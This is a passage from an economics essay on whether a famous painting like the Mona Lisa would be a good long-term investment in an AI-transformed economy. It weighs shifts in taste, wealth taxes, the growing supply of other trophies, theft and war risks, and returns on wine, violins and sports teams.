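g > ρ + θg + h

This example assumes growth of 30 percent, impatience (ρ) of 1 percent and upkeep of 0.5 percent. If θ, the rate at which extra money loses its value, is 0.53, lending returns about 17 percent a year, and the painting returns over 12 percentage points more. If θ is 1, lending returns 31 percent, slightly more than the painting. Economists don't know θ well enough to say which case is right, and shares in a successful AI company could return more than either the painting or lending.

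Rich people might compete over private space stations, laboratories or gifts to charity instead of paintings. Art has the advantage of a long tradition and of museums that keep telling the public which works matter, but people who made their money from AI might find something else more impressive.

### What could reduce demand

Changes in taste have sharply reduced the prices of expensive paintings before. In 1904 the engineer John Aird paid £5,250 for Lawrence Alma-Tadema's *The Finding of Moses*. By the 1940s Victorian painting was so unfashionable that the picture sold for a few hundred pounds. It sold for $35.9 million in 2010, but Aird's heirs did not benefit from the recovery.

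Even among artists who stay famous, relative prices change a lot. Chanel and colleagues compared the prices of 32 painters with those of Renoir, before and after the 1960s. Seurat's paintings went from slightly cheaper than Renoir's to almost four times as expensive, while Derain's relative price fell by about half. The Mona Lisa is better known than any of their works, which probably makes a collapse in its value less likely. But because nearly everyone already knows it, it also has less room to become more popular.

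Taxes could hurt more directly. A wealth tax of 2 percent a year on a $62 billion painting would come to more than $1.2 billion, and the painting produces no income to pay it, whereas a landlord can use the rent. But governments often tax art lightly. France exempted it from the general wealth tax it levied until 2017. If other countries did the same while taxing shares and land heavily, rich people would have another reason to buy art.

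A trophy's price also depends on the supply of other unique objects, which has no fixed limit. Collectors in 2050 might want the first robot to walk on Mars or the notebook in which a researcher sketched the first superintelligence. Robot archaeologists could dig up thousands of Greek statues, and living artists will keep making new work. If the very rich spend $100 billion a year on trophies, the average price is $100 million when they buy a thousand and $10 million when they buy ten thousand.

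Buyers might well be just as happy with a Martian robot as with most paintings. The few paintings that everyone recognises seem safer, because that much fame takes a long time to build.

### Keeping a painting for fifty years

An investor who plans to hold a painting for decades has to keep it safe the whole time. If the chance of losing it is one in 500 each year, the chance of losing it within fifty years is almost 10 percent. In 1990, thieves dressed as policemen took thirteen works, including a Vermeer, from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston. The museum had no theft insurance and has never recovered any of the works. In October 2025, thieves climbed through a window at the Louvre and left within minutes with crown jewels valued at €88 million.

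Fame gives a painting some protection, since a thief can't openly sell a picture that everyone recognises. But it also attracts people who want attention. In 1956 a visitor threw a stone at the Mona Lisa and chipped the paint near the elbow, and the painting now hangs behind bulletproof glass. Accidents also damage paintings. In 2006 the casino owner Steve Wynn had agreed to sell Picasso's *Le Rêve* for $139 million when he put his elbow through the canvas. The buyer, Steven Cohen, paid $155 million for the repaired picture in 2013.

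Insurance can cover the financial loss if the insurer is large enough. Insurers can easily cover an ordinary collection, but few would want to risk $62 billion on one painting. The Cato Institute points out that studies of art returns have tended to leave out seriously damaged paintings and the costs of insurance, maintenance and restoration, which makes the returns look higher and the risks smaller than they were.

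War and revolution are greater dangers. David and colleagues found that British art returns plummeted when wars began, just when frightened owners might most want to sell. Some owners lose the art itself. The Klimt portrait that sold in 2025 belonged to the Lederer family of Vienna when the Nazis seized it. The family got it back only after the war, and a fire in 1945 destroyed many of their other Klimts. In 1918 the Soviet government nationalised the Moscow merchant Sergei Shchukin's Matisses and Picassos. His heirs never recovered the paintings, which are still in Russian museums.

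A painting is easier to move than a skyscraper, so its owner can sometimes get it out of a hostile government's reach. But hiding it doesn't preserve its full value, because a respectable buyer will want proof of ownership and a court that will uphold it. An asset meant to survive the upheaval of superintelligence therefore depends on today's legal system surviving too. Shares and land also depend on this, which is one of the less obvious assumptions in Aschenbrenner's forecast. Voters who had lost their wages might change the rules of ownership for art, as they might for land.

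### Wine, violins and football teams

Other scarce objects have often been better investments than paintings. Renneboog compares their average real returns:

| Asset | Real return a year |
|---|---|
| Leading red Bordeaux wines | 9.74% |
| Stamps | 5.60% |
| White diamonds | 5.23% |
| Gold | 4.25% |
| Classic cars | 3.69% |
| Violins | 3.68% |
| Paintings | 2.49% |
| Sculptures | 1.11% |

Some of these series are probably shorter than the one for paintings, so small differences mean little. Wine has a special advantage because each bottle of a famous vintage that someone drinks makes the rest scarcer. But wine eventually spoils, and a chemist with a good enough machine might copy the taste. Similarly, laboratories can now grow diamonds, so their past return is a poor guide to the future.

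Old violins are closer to the Mona Lisa. Several hundred instruments by Antonio Stradivari survive. In blind tests, professional soloists have generally failed to tell his violins from good new ones and have often preferred the new ones. His violins are still extremely expensive, which suggests that buyers pay for his name and the instrument's history as well as the sound. An owner can also lend one to a leading soloist, whose concerts add to that history.

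Not Boring recommends sports teams to anyone rich enough to buy one. The total value of the National Football League's 32 teams rose 20 percent, from $190 billion in 2024 to $228 billion in 2025. The ten most valuable teams rose 24.3 percent and the others 17.8 percent. The current owners of the Golden State Warriors basketball team bought it for $450 million in 2010, and Not Boring now values it at $11 billion, a gain of about 24 percent a year. However, most team values are estimates, not sale prices.

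Unlike a painting, a sports team earns money from tickets and television. If a team pays its owner 2 percent of its value each year, its price can grow 2 percentage points more slowly than the total return on other assets, and the owner will still match that return. The income also helps a cautious buyer judge whether the price is reasonable. It may last even as machines become more capable, because people still watch human chess players although computers have beaten the best of them since the 1990s.

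The number of teams isn't fixed, however. The National Football League had 13 in 1960, and its owners have since admitted new teams and absorbed a rival league. Anyone who buys a team therefore relies on a few dozen other owners to keep teams scarce. Those owners have good reason to limit expansion, since each new team takes a share of the television money, but they may admit one for a large enough entry fee.
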